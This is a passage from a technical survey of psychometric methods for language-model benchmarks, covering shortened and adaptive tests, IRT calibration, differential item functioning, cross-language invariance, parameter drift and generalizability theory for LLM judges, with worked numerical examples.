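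A short test can closely reproduce the full ranking and still omit rare content, because that content barely affects the total score. AIR-Bench covers 314 risk categories. Spagliardi and colleagues found that six adaptive items ranked models much as the full benchmark does, with a correlation of 0.91. But six items can cover only a tiny fraction of the categories, so the test would probably miss a model that is unsafe in only one of the others.

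Before selecting items, Li and colleagues removed every item that more than 95% of models passed. In a safety benchmark, this rule would remove an item that 96% of models handle safely, even though that item identifies the 4% that do not.

Selecting items for a shorter test can narrow its range of difficulty as well as its content. On MMLU-Pro, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) finds that one selection method concentrates on questions of medium difficulty, while three others, including random sampling, represent the benchmark more broadly. The range of difficulty mattered on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items. Spagliardi and colleagues' fixed short form of 68 items reached a rank correlation of only 0.68 with the full benchmark, but the correlation rose to 0.84 when they required equal numbers of items from each quarter of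 the difficulty range. The same requirement made little difference on most of the other benchmarks and slightly lowered the correlation on some.

Ai2 also used BenchMIRT to shorten its 16 benchmarks. The most informative 10% of the questions, with a mix of difficulties, gave nearly the same estimates of models' reasoning and safety abilities as the full set. However, BenchMIRT defines the abilities in this comparison, and the questions came from the data used to fit it. The plain average score was slightly better at predicting which models would do best on randomly held-out items, perhaps because it also reflects things that the two main abilities leave out.

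Ai2 warns that someone could use the same estimates to weaken a safety benchmark. A developer could delete the questions that best separate safe models from unsafe ones, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass. Ai2 thinks greater openness about what questions measure is worth this risk, partly because other tools already allow such trimming.

### Content constraints set by experts

Experts can read the items that selection would drop and keep any that cover important content. They can also protect such content in advance with a test plan that lists the topics, the minimum share of items for each, and any items that every model must answer. The software then picks the most informative item from whichever topic is furthest below its share.

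In the medical example, protecting the rare topic reduces precision only slightly. Thirty well-matched diagnosis items give total information of 16.9 and a standard error of 0.24. Replacing three of them with drug-interaction items lowers the information to about 15.3 and raises the standard error to 0.26. In an adaptive test, this kind of plan also makes results easier to compare, because every model answers the same mix of topics even though the items differ.

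Li and colleagues say that shortened benchmarks need such balancing to remain valid, although their published algorithm does not include it. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark built using both statistical selection and a content audit. The builders checked coverage of task types, roles and scenarios, and when several items tested almost the same thing, they preferred the one with the best fit, stability and coverage. Builders also have to watch for items that share a scenario or sentence structure, because such items can violate local independence. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) recommends controlling this overlap both in the item bank and in the rule that selects from it.

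A topic's share of a short test can still be too small to reveal a weakness. A model with only a 50% chance of answering each drug-interaction item correctly would pass all three one time in eight. Even if it failed them, the ability estimate would hardly change, because the items have low discrimination. If a weakness in a topic would be serious enough to stop a model's release, the builder should give every model all the items on that topic and report the result separately.

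## Whether item parameters hold for other models and languages

Short and adaptive tests score new models using item parameters estimated from earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, treat each item's difficulty and discrimination as fixed when they estimate the ability of a model outside their calibration pool. These parameters may be inaccurate even for the models in the pool, or they may not apply to the new model.

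### Few test-takers and many items

Psychometricians developed their estimation programs for human exams, which, unlike benchmarks, have more test-takers than items. People also answer independently, and their abilities roughly follow a bell curve. Language models' abilities often form clusters instead, and many models are fine-tunes (versions with some further training) or merges (combinations of several models' weights) that share a base model.

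Adding items does not make up for having too few models to estimate item parameters, because each new item adds unknown parameters and only one answer per model. The table shows the smallest possible standard errors for an item with a = 1 and b = 0, assuming the models' abilities are known exactly and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Independent models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
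|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Real errors are larger because the program has to estimate the abilities too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites 200 test-takers as the classical minimum for a stable two-parameter analysis, and describes an attempt with 15 language models. The Rasch model worked and preserved the language models' ranking. The two-parameter model failed to converge, even with a penalty that pulled every discrimination towards 1. Its ability estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where values beyond ±4 are normally rare. The penalty had kept the discriminations small, so the program stretched the abilities and difficulties. The resulting ranking still correlated at 0.986 with the original, so a sensible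 ranking is poor evidence that the item parameters are usable.

When the models in a pool have clustered abilities, their answers may also fail to determine an item's curve between the clusters. Suppose half the models have θ = −1.5, half have θ = 1.5, and an item separates the two halves perfectly. With a = 5, curves with b = −0.5 and b = 0.5 both fit these answers almost perfectly. But for a new model at θ = 0, the first curve predicts a 0.92 chance of success and the second a 0.08 chance. Adding more models at −1.5 and 1.5 would not show which curve is right.

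In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these problems by simulation. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, and compared four estimators across 18,000 conditions. The estimators were marginal maximum likelihood (which averages over an assumed distribution of ability instead of estimating each ability separately), MCMC, variational inference, and a neural estimator like the one Zhou and colleagues introduced.

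The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the ones that scale could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. A builder with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have no good option. Simulation lets researchers compare estimates with known true values, but simulated answers follow the formula that generated them. Real answers often don't, so errors on real benchmarks may be larger.

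### Near-copies of the same model

A large pool of models can contain much less information than its size suggests. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, calibrated all 14,042 MMLU items on 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 of these were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of base family and size.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula to estimate the cost of such dependence. If n models fall into groups of m, and answers to an item correlate at ρ within a group, the item's proportion correct is about as precise as it would be with

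n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20 and an invented correlation of 0.5, this gives 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95. The best possible standard error for difficulty in the table above would then be about 0.23 instead of 0.07.

Paquin and Jain regard the redundancy as harmless for item parameters. When they calibrated the items separately on two random halves of the model pool, the difficulties correlated at 0.992. But both halves contain fine-tunes of the same base models, so they share those models' quirks. The result shows that another sample from the same leaderboard would give similar difficulties, but not whether a new family of models would.

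### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A test has measurement invariance across groups if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each response, whichever group they belong to. For a right-or-wrong item:

P(Y = 1 | θ, group) = P(Y = 1 | θ)

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able members of different groups have different chances of passing it. A difference in raw pass rates does not establish DIF, because one group may be more able. The usual check is the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares the groups within bands of similar total score. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) traces the method to biostatistics in 1959.

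In a hypothetical example, two developers have 20 models each. The two groups perform equally well on the rest of the test, with ten weaker and ten stronger models in each.

| Ability band | Group 1: pass | Group 1: fail | Group 2: pass | Group 2: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Stronger | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Group 1 passes the item at a rate of 0.8 and group 2 at a rate of 0.5. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio α combines the bands. In each band, one multiplies group 1's passes by group 2's failures and divides by the number of models, then does the same for group 1's failures and group 2's passes. The ratio of the two sums is

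α = (7 × 7/20 + 9 × 3/20) / (3 × 3/20 + 1 × 7/20) = 4.75

So at the same level of ability, group 1's odds of success are nearly five times group 2's. Testers often convert α to another scale, using a formula that *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives as −2.35 ln(α). Here the result is −3.66, and the negative sign means that the item favours group 1. By a common convention, absolute values below 1 are negligible (category A), those from 1 to 1.5 are moderate (B) and those above 1.5 are large (C). A difference of 1 means, for example, that one group has a 0.50 chance of success and the other about 0.40.

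Even a difference as large as −3.66 is a reason to read the item rather than delete it. The difference may be due to chance, since with 20 models per group the 95% interval for the gap in pass rates runs from about 0.02 to 0.58. In a benchmark of 1,000 sound items, a 5% significance test would flag about 50 by chance. To allow for this on HarmBench, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* took its cut-offs from 5,000 simulated response matrices with no DIF. The gap may also reflect a real difference in knowledge. If the item is about organic chemistry and the first developer trained its models on more chemistry, the item is measuring what a science benchmark should measure. If the first developer's training data included the question and its answer, the first group's scores on the item are not valid, even though its wording is sound.

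The comparison is also relative, because it uses the rest of the test to judge which models have equal ability. If most of the other items unfairly favour group 2, a fair item will appear to favour group 1. If every item favours group 1 by the same amount, the advantage will look like higher ability and the method won't detect it. The Mantel–Haenszel method can also miss an item that favours one group among weak models and the other among strong ones, because the differences cancel out.

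Paquin and Jain applied the method to MMLU, dividing the models into ten ability bands and comparing other families with 319 Llama models. They found moderate or large differential item functioning (DIF) in 42.9% of items for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Only 4,714 of the 14,042 items had negligible DIF (category A) for all three families.

The high rates suggest that a single list of item difficulties does not describe any model family exactly, but they do not show that two-thirds of MMLU is biased. The Solar models derive largely from one base model, and if that model never learned a certain fact, most of its fine-tunes will fail the question together. The test then counts one gap in knowledge many times.

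### The same questions in other languages

Translation is a harder test of invariance because it changes the wording of every item. Researchers in human testing have found that unfamiliar vocabulary, format changes or cultural differences can make translated items easier or harder. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for similar shifts among language models. They ran 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU items in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

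The researchers fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter formulas separately for each language and, on Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas. They used Kendall's W to measure how far the languages agreed on the order of the items. W is 1 when every language gives the same order. When the orders are unrelated, W averages one divided by the number of languages, which is 0.09 for MGSM and 0.14 for Global MMLU.

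| Item parameter | Formula | W on MGSM | W on Global MMLU, range across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | One-parameter | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | Three-parameter | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | Two-parameter | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that difficulty transfers reliably across languages and discrimination does not. Their conclusion about discrimination is convincing. Separate analyses of two halves of the models gave similar parameters within a language, so noise alone does not explain the low agreement on discrimination across languages. But "reliably" is too strong for difficulty. A W of 0.54 across 11 languages is equivalent to an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs of languages. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu.

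They also looked for individual items whose relative difficulty shifts between languages. The same models are usually weaker in Swahili than in English, so nearly every item looks harder. To separate this general change from shifts in individual items, the researchers used anchor items, which they assumed kept their relative difficulty in translation. If the anchors are 0.4 units harder in Swahili on average and another item is 1.9 units harder, that item has shifted by 1.5 units beyond the general change.

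By this measure, an average of 48.3% of the tested MGSM items differed significantly from English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, and Swahili was highest at 69%. For the flagged items on both benchmarks, a typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

The exact percentages depend on the method. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages in the same data, so the remaining items were bound to look less stable. The significance test also treats related models as independent and uses the one-parameter formula. Under that formula, an item with an unusual discrimination can appear to change difficulty when models are weaker in one language, even if the translation is perfect. But shifts of 38 points are too large for these problems to explain all of them. Reviewers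 can check flagged items against the original wording.

Anyone who wants a shorter multilingual test needs to know whether items chosen in one language still rank models properly in another. The researchers kept the most informative half of the items in one language and correlated models' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on the full benchmark in another language. None of these models had been used to choose the items.

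| Basis for choosing items | Rank correlation, MGSM | Rank correlation, Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter formula | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter formula | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Three-parameter formula | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Average accuracy, without IRT | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The choice of formula made almost no difference on MGSM. On Global MMLU, the extra parameters made the short test worse, and plain accuracy worked as well as any formula. A benchmark builder who plans to reuse the selected items in other languages has little reason to choose them by discrimination.

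### Interactions between particular models and items

DIF analysis requires someone to name the groups in advance. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) can reveal differences that nobody has thought to look for. It starts from the Rasch model and places every model and every item on a map:

P = σ(θ + β − distance)

Here β is the item's easiness, and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. Suppose two models both have θ = 1 and an item has β = 0. If one model is at a distance of 0.5 and the other at a distance of 2, the first has a 0.62 chance of passing and the second has a 0.27 chance. In the Rasch model, their chances would be equal on every item.

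*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items. Items from the same task often grouped by their correct answer. For example, the Navigation items formed two clusters, one of the 145 items whose answer is "No" and one of the 105 whose answer is "Yes".

The researchers measured this by checking how often an item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task shared its answer, and corrected the rate for chance as in Cohen's kappa. The corrected agreement was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

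On Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, the model BgGPT passed all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and failed all 128 whose answer is "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their accuracies are 49% and 51%, but neither model shows any sign of solving the puzzles. As with the bAbI items about wolves and sheep, the order of difficulty depends on the model being tested.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse on items with a particular answer, and ranked the models with and without it. A version of Phi-3 and a DeepSeek model had 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Removing the term moved Phi-3 from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th, leaving them 717 places apart. The median model moved 61 places, or 22 when the researchers let the tendencies differ by task.

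These rank changes are of limited use because they depend on a convention. A model that is better on everything would produce the same data as one with a positive tendency for every answer, so the researchers made each model's tendencies add up to zero across the 41 different answers, weighting every answer equally. Seventeen of those answers are numbers that occur only in Object Counting, a task with 250 items. If every item were weighted equally instead, each model's average tendency would be zero and removing it would change no ranks. The 2,158 disagreements are solid evidence that the two models differ, but the 717 places do not measure the size of that difference.

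Part of the pattern comes from how the evaluator scores answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, the evaluator kept the prompt the same and compared the probabilities of either the option letters or the options' full text. Grouping by correct answer was 0.09 higher with letters than with full text, on the same chance-corrected scale. Excluding one small model reduced the difference to 0.06, so that model accounted for almost a third of the effect.

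Across 17 models, the correlation between rankings by answer letter and by option text fell from 0.98 to 0.88 when researchers adjusted for each model's preference for particular letters. A benchmark builder who suspects that letters distort the scores should score the option text instead of adjusting for letter preferences, if that is closer to how people will use the model.

### Drift from older to newer models

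Item parameters can also go out of date, which psychometricians call item parameter drift. A question becomes easier if it leaks into training data, and a new training method may help with some kinds of questions more than others.

Drift can bias an ability estimate without warning. Suppose a test has 200 items with a = 1 and b = 0, and a new model with θ = 0 has seen 40 of them in training. It passes those 40 and half of the remaining 160, or 120 in total. The estimated ability is ln(120/80), or 0.41, with a standard error of 0.14. The estimate is too high by almost three times the reported standard error because the calculation assumes that the old difficulties still apply.

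Paquin and Jain measured drift by calibrating MMLU separately on 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and on 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.832. Measurement error alone would have limited the correlation to 0.967, so the corrected correlation is about 0.86, and the two groups did not share roughly a quarter of the variation in difficulty. Some of this may reflect guessing, since many of the early models were probably close to chance on MMLU, and the difficulties estimated from them would partly reflect which option letters they preferred. But both groups are now old, and item difficulties may well differ more between either group and the models of late 2026.

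Drift can cancel out the advantage of a carefully chosen short test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* selected 10% of the items in several benchmarks using only weaker models, then tested the selections on the strongest 30% of models. Random items gave better results than every structured method, including one based on IRT, except augmented inverse probability weighting, which corrects its predictions with a random sample of real answers. The study split models by strength rather than age, but a builder who calibrates on this year's models and tests next year's faces much the same problem.

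### Keeping a calibration current

Anchor items can link an old calibration to a new one. The builder gives the same anchors to old and new models, shifts the new scale until the anchors' average difficulty matches the old average, and then checks which other items have changed in difficulty. The method depends on the anchors' own difficulty staying stable, so it makes sense for experts to choose them for their content and keep them unpublished.

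Some of the anchors may have DIF, which distorts the comparison. A common safeguard, called purification, is to remove the flagged items and match the groups again on the rest. Paquin and Jain did this by matching again on their 4,714 category A items. Their first analysis had flagged science and mathematics items about seven percentage points more often than other items, and the difference remained after purification. This supports their comparison, but neither they nor Dhar and colleagues tested whether anchors make the scores of new models more accurate.

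Recalibration means estimating the item parameters again with new models in the pool. The evidence that builders rarely need to do this is weak. *RIDE* (2025) calibrated 2,000 mathematics items on 35 models, then added two weaker models and found almost the same order of difficulty (rank correlation 1.00). Sun and colleagues left out each of their 12 models in turn, and the difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. In both studies, the original and repeated calibrations used nearly all the same answers, so high agreement was almost inevitable. A more demanding check is to calibrate on older models alone, predict the answers of newer ones, and compare the error with that of a fresh calibration.

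A few results from a new model may help predict its other scores more than many results from older models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted 27 newly released models' scores on whole benchmarks, using data from before each release and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error fell by almost half when the method had five of those scores instead of one, and by almost three-quarters when it had ten. Some of this fall is automatic, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with no error. The paper's conclusion that a small new evaluation helps more than data from additional older models is still plausible. That conclusion suggests giving every new model some random items along with the ones selected using an old calibration.

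Removing near-duplicate models prevents a popular base model from dominating the calibration. How much this changes the results depends on what is being measured. When Paquin and Jain reduced their 1,000 models to the 869 distinct ones, the correlations between ability and sensitivity to complex reasoning changed by no more than 0.002. But the share of the overall top 50 models that fell outside the top 50 on science and mathematics rose from 22% to 28.8%. Many fine-tunes of the same base models still remained. Keeping only one model per family would remove more of the dependence, but it may leave too few models, since 50 are not enough for a stable two-parameter analysis.

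Builders can instead keep the related models and account for their relatedness when estimating uncertainty. One way is to repeat the calibration many times, each time drawing whole families at random instead of individual models, and to report how much the item parameters and rankings vary. Paquin and Jain faced the same problem among items, since MMLU's questions come in 57 subject blocks. When they analysed how text features predict difficulty, treating subjects instead of single items as the independent units raised the standard errors by a median factor of 1.65. They also caution that their fast variational estimator understates uncertainty, so a builder who uses such an estimator should take intervals from repeated calibrations and report the number of families alongside the number of models.

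## Generalizability theory: how far a score depends on items, prompts and judges

A benchmark score depends on choices that the builder could reasonably have made differently, such as which items to include, how to word the prompt and who judges the answers. Researchers use generalizability theory to estimate how much each choice affects scores, and to predict how reliable the scores would be with more items, prompts or judges. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and language testers have long used it to plan examinations.

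The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, usually the models. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the items, the prompt wording or the judge. The researcher must decide which alternatives, such as other prompt wordings, would be equally acceptable. Reliability is then how well a score from a few conditions represents the average score over all the acceptable ones.

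### Two annotators and four answers

The simplest design has one facet. Suppose two annotators rate the same four answers from 0 to 5. The answers are the object of measurement and the annotators are the facet.

| Answer | Annotator A | Annotator B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first stage of the analysis, the G study (generalizability study), divides the variation in the ratings into variance components. An ordinary analysis of variance gives mean squares of 6.17 for answers, 0.50 for annotators and 0.17 for the remainder. The first two each contain the remainder plus a multiple of their own component. The multiple is the number of ratings behind each mean, which is two for an answer and four for an annotator:

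- Answers: (6.17 − 0.17) / 2 = 3.00
- Annotators: (0.50 − 0.17) / 4 = 0.08
- Remainder: 0.17

The component for answers is the signal. The component for annotators reflects a difference in severity, since A gives half a point more than B on average. The remainder combines random error with disagreement about which answers are better.

For ranking the answers, the reliability of a single annotator is 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.17), or 0.95. Severity does not count as error here, because a generous annotator raises every rating by the same amount. If the level of the rating matters, severity counts as error too, and reliability is 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.08 + 0.17), or 0.92.

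Agreement between annotators is this one-facet case. For labels with two categories, the calculation that includes severity gives almost exactly Cohen's kappa.

The second stage, the D study (decision study), predicts the reliability of other designs by dividing each error component by the number of conditions the scores average over. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example using simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. For human raters, the variance component is 0.871 for the requests and 0.391 for the residual. The reliability for ranking is therefore 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69, with one rater and 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/3), or 0.87, with three.

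### Models, items and prompts

Benchmarks usually have several facets. Suppose every model in a group answers every item under every prompt wording. This design is crossed and allows a separate variance component for each facet and each combination of facets. The variances in this example are invented.

| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.010 | Some models are better than others |
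| Item | 0.080 | Some items are harder for every model |
| Prompt | 0.001 | Some wordings lower every model's score |
| Model × item | 0.030 | Models differ in which items they find hard |
| Model × prompt | 0.002 | Models differ in which wordings suit them |
| Item × prompt | 0.002 | Some wordings make particular items harder |
| Residual | 0.090 | Everything else, including chance |

Only components that involve the models can change their order. The relative error therefore contains the two interactions with the model and the residual, where nᵢ is the number of items and nₚ the number of prompts:

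relative error = σ²(model × item)/nᵢ + σ²(model × prompt)/nₚ + σ²(residual)/(nᵢnₚ)

The absolute error adds everything that shifts all the scores together:

absolute error = relative error + σ²(item)/nᵢ + σ²(prompt)/nₚ + σ²(item × prompt)/(nᵢnₚ)

Each has its own coefficient:

relative coefficient (G) = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + relative error)

absolute coefficient (dependability) = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + absolute error)

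With 100 items and one prompt, the relative error is 0.0003 + 0.002 + 0.0009 = 0.0032, so G is 0.010 / 0.0132, or 0.76. The absolute error is 0.0032 + 0.0008 + 0.001 + 0.00002 = 0.00502, so dependability is 0.67. The table compares this with other designs.

| Design | Answers per model | G | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one prompt | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
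| 100 items, each under five prompts | 500 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 20 items, each under five prompts | 100 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 100 items, 20 under each of five prompts | 100 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Using ten times as many items raises G only from 0.76 to 0.83. Adding items can't raise G above 0.010 / 0.012, or 0.833, because the model × prompt component is divided only by the number of prompts. Using five prompts instead raises G to 0.92 and requires half as many answers as using ten times as many items.

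The last row is a nested design, in which each prompt has its own items. It needs no more responses from each model than the first row, yet both coefficients are much higher because the scores average over five prompts without losing any items. A builder who has already chosen 100 items could get this improvement by dividing them among five prompt wordings, with the same assignment for every model. However, a nested design cannot separate the prompt-by-item interaction from the item effect, so the G study should use a crossed design.

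All these figures treat the prompts as a random facet, meaning that the ones used stand in for other acceptable wordings. If a company will only ever use one particular prompt, the researcher can treat that prompt as fixed. The model × prompt component then becomes part of what the company wants to measure. With the same data, G for 100 items rises from 0.76 to 0.012 / 0.0132, or 0.91, but the result applies only to that prompt.

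### Ranking models or passing a threshold

The relative coefficient is the right one for a leaderboard where every model answers the same items. The absolute coefficient matters when someone compares a score with scores from another set of items or with a fixed threshold, such as a minimum pass rate for release.

The two purposes can favour different designs. In the table, replacing 100 items under one prompt with 20 items under five prompts slightly improves the ranking but lowers dependability from 0.67 to 0.59, because the average difficulty of 20 items depends more on which items happen to be chosen than the average of 100 does.

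A standard error is often more useful than a coefficient for deciding whether a model passes a threshold. With 100 items and one prompt, the absolute standard error is √0.00502, or about 7 percentage points, so a model that scores 75% has not clearly passed a 70% threshold.

The choice of judge can also shift all the scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three language models that judged the responses accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average safety rate, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came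 from the choice of items.

On AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. On the same budget, using more judges and fewer items would reduce the standard error by only 9%. A standard error calculated from the items alone would leave out differences between judges, so it would shrink as the builder added items even if a different judge would have given a very different safety rate.

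Testers sometimes report a version of dependability for a particular pass mark, which adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to both the numerator and the denominator. In the example with 100 items, if the average score is 0.70, the index is 0.67 for a pass mark of 0.70 and 0.80 for a pass mark of 0.80.

This index differs from the chance of a correct decision, although the two are easy to confuse. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compared them on constructed science answers whose correct marks were known. At four pass marks, a language-model judge made the right pass-or-fail decision for 90% to 96% of the answers, while the index ran from 0.52 to 0.74. Even when Zhu calculated it from the correct marks, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68. Part of the error it counts comes from the choice of checklist points, and that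 part would remain even if the judge never made a mistake.

### Why repeated runs of one judge overstate reliability

Researchers who use a language model as a judge often run it several times on the same answers and report how well the runs agree. In generalizability theory, this analysis treats the run as the only random facet. The judge's preferences and the prompt's effects on its scores repeat from run to run, so they count as signal.

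Kishore's simulated data show how much difference this can make. Three language-model judges each rated the 120 requests five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions, giving 7,200 ratings.

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Request (the signal) | 1.089 |
| Prompt severity | 0.053 |
| Judge severity | 0.077 |
| Request × prompt | 0.052 |
| Request × judge | 0.154 |
| Prompt × judge | 0.009 |
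| Request × prompt × judge | 0.072 |
| Run-to-run variation and residual | 0.108 |

For a single judge with a single prompt, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.91 and 0.94. The variance components give a value in the same range, (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93, if every interaction with the request counts as signal. But if another acceptable judge or prompt could have been used, those interactions count as error, so G is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74 and dependability is 0.67.

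The D study shows which extra ratings are worth paying for.

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Ratings per request | G | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Five runs of one judge are less useful than one run each of three judges. This result depends on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, so a real project needs its own G study. But the overstatement occurs whenever judges or prompts rank the answers differently.

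Software can make repeated runs look more consistent than they are. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of language-model judges, reports that the service relaying requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

Agreement between different raters can similarly overstate reliability if they all mark the same task. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed the marks that two human examiners and seven language models gave to 120 essays in Chinese, four from each of 30 students. The table shows the reliability of one rater's mark on one essay, first for that task alone and then as a measure of how well the student would do on other tasks of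 the same type.

| Raters and task | Same task | Other tasks of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, story | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Humans, email | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Language models, story | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Language models, email | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The examiners agreed more closely on the emails than on the stories, but an email mark was a slightly less reliable guide to the student's writing. Students who wrote one email well often wrote the other less well, and agreement about a single email doesn't measure this variation.

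With two tasks of each type and two raters, G was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the language models. The models, which included ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the gap may not apply to current ones. The estimates of how human raters differ are also very rough because the study had only two. Some variance estimates were negative, which can happen by chance when the true value is small, and the researchers replaced them with zero.

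### The limit with a single judge

When a language model marks a benchmark's answers, adding items cannot remove the judge's preference for particular models. If one judge marks an unlimited number of items, the highest possible G is

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge))

Anand measured this ceiling with 350,000 judgements. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, using items from three public benchmarks and a fourth set chosen because its items separated the systems well. Six of the judges were current models, and the other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. The last two columns show how many judges a 30-item test would need to reach a G of 0.8, with three runs each.

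| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Selected items | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |

A reliability figure means little unless the researcher says which judges it covers, because the ceiling depends heavily on the panel. The ceiling also depends on the marking instructions. Anand compared a general marking scheme with the one designed for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The MT-Bench scheme uses a 1–10 scale and supplies reference answers for some items. On matched data, switching from the general scheme to the MT-Bench scheme raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

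Asking judges to choose the better of two answers raised the ceiling to 0.99, almost removing it. The estimate is based on 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval, 0.93, is still well above the ceiling for MT-Bench. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a builder who uses such comparisons needs to run each one in both orders.

Anand also calculated how far apart two systems' scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant. For MT-Bench, with 80 items and one judge, the minimum was 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17.

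This is a good reason to doubt small gains, but it does not show that all 17 were noise. The minimum comes from the panel that includes the weak judge. The formula also assumes that a judge's preferences for one system are unrelated to its preferences for the other. But many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge will probably treat the two alike, which makes smaller differences detectable. The 42 systems are also only 14 models, with three prompt configurations each.

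### Judges that share a mistake

Neither averaging over judges nor taking a majority vote of annotators removes an error that they all share. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every language-model judge favour longer requests. The average over four prompts and three judges had a G of 0.93, correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings, and passed the usual tests of agreement with people. Yet it rose by 0.23 points more than the human ratings did for each standard deviation of extra length. The bias raised the reliability estimate because it made the variance component for requests larger.

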